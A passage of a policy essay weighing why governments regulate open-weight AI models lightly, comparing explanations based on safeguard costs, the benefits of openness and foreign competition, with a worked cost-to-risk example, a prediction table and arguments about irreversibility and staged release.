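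The climate record is also a reason not to take such fears on trust. In a 2019 study, Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence of carbon leakage from European manufacturing. Free permits may have prevented it, or companies may have exaggerated the threat. Fear of foreign AI is better founded in one way, because the rival models already exist. But the people who raise it often mean lost market share and influence rather than misuse. A country could lose the whole market for open models without those models becoming any more dangerous to its citizens.

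Foreign competition can also raise a rule's cost per unit of risk removed. In the enactment condition, C / R < S / W, let the right side be 1.5 as before. Suppose a rule requiring durable safeguards costs 4 and would remove 10 units of risk if every developer of capable open models complied. Its ratio is 0.4, so it meets the condition. If foreign developers of equally capable models ignore the rule, it might remove only 1 unit. The ratio then rises to 4 and the rule fails, even though the safeguards cost the same. So foreign competition is partly an alternative to the cost explanation and partly a reason why mitigation costs so much per unit of risk removed.

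### What would tell the explanations apart

The most useful evidence would come if durable safeguards became cheap. Suppose a developer released a frontier model trained on filtered data, and independent testers tried for months to restore the missing knowledge and failed. The cost view predicts that governments would then begin to require such filtering, while the other explanations sometimes predict different results. The EU could probably act first, because revising a code of practice is easier than passing a law.

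| Development | If cost is the reason | If the benefits of openness are the reason | If foreign rivals are the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards become cheap and harmless to ordinary users, but Chinese developers don't use them | Governments require them | Governments may require them | Governments leave domestic developers alone |
| Safeguards become cheap but hamper some biologists, and foreign developers use them too | Governments require them | Governments exempt researchers or require nothing | Governments may require them |
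| Safeguards stay poor, but Chinese companies stop publishing capable models | Little changes | Little changes | Restrictions become more likely |

Something like the last row could come about if Chinese officials strictly applied the simplified licensing in their export controls, or if the US and Chinese governments agreed to limit open releases. If Congress then kept promoting American open weights, that would suggest that fear of China had served more to justify the policy than to motivate it.

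A serious attack using a downloaded model would be a poor test of why open weights had been treated leniently, because public alarm might lead to a restriction whatever the reason.

### Neglect, or good policy?

Calling open weights neglected means only that they are lightly regulated, which may be right. The 2024 Commerce report made a reasonable case for light regulation. Restrictions would certainly impose costs, the extra danger was unproven, and a government that waits can act later with better evidence. Open models also help people make AI safer. Chen and colleagues' AI agents used small open models to develop methods for reducing misbehaviour, and outside researchers can't retrain a model without its weights. Hedlin gives a reason to do more than tolerate open models, which is that safer American ones could win users who would otherwise build on Chinese ones. That might reduce accidents,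 but attackers would still choose whichever model was easiest to misuse.

The main reply is that waiting for evidence is riskier when a decision is irreversible. A regulator who finds a fault in a hosted model can have it fixed, but by the time anyone has evidence that an open model is dangerous, people already have copies. The evidence can then only improve decisions about later models, which may be much more dangerous if capabilities grow quickly.

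Regulators can also underestimate danger when they assess marginal risk one release at a time. If each new open model is 5% more dangerous than the best one already public, a regulator might approve every one as a negligible change, but after 12 releases the danger would be 80% higher (1.05¹² ≈ 1.8). Supporters of open weights can answer that defences improve too, and that defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws. Whether defences keep pace probably depends on the risk. Companies can often fix software within days, whereas developing a vaccine takes months at best.

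As a compromise between publishing a model's weights at once and never publishing them, a developer could run the model on its own servers for some months, watch how people misuse it, and then decide whether to release the weights. OpenAI did something similar in 2019, when it published its GPT-2 language model in stages over nine months. Waiting would delay the benefits of openness rather than give them up, and a regulator could easily check that a developer had waited. Foreign competition is again a problem, because a six-month wait achieves little if someone else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.
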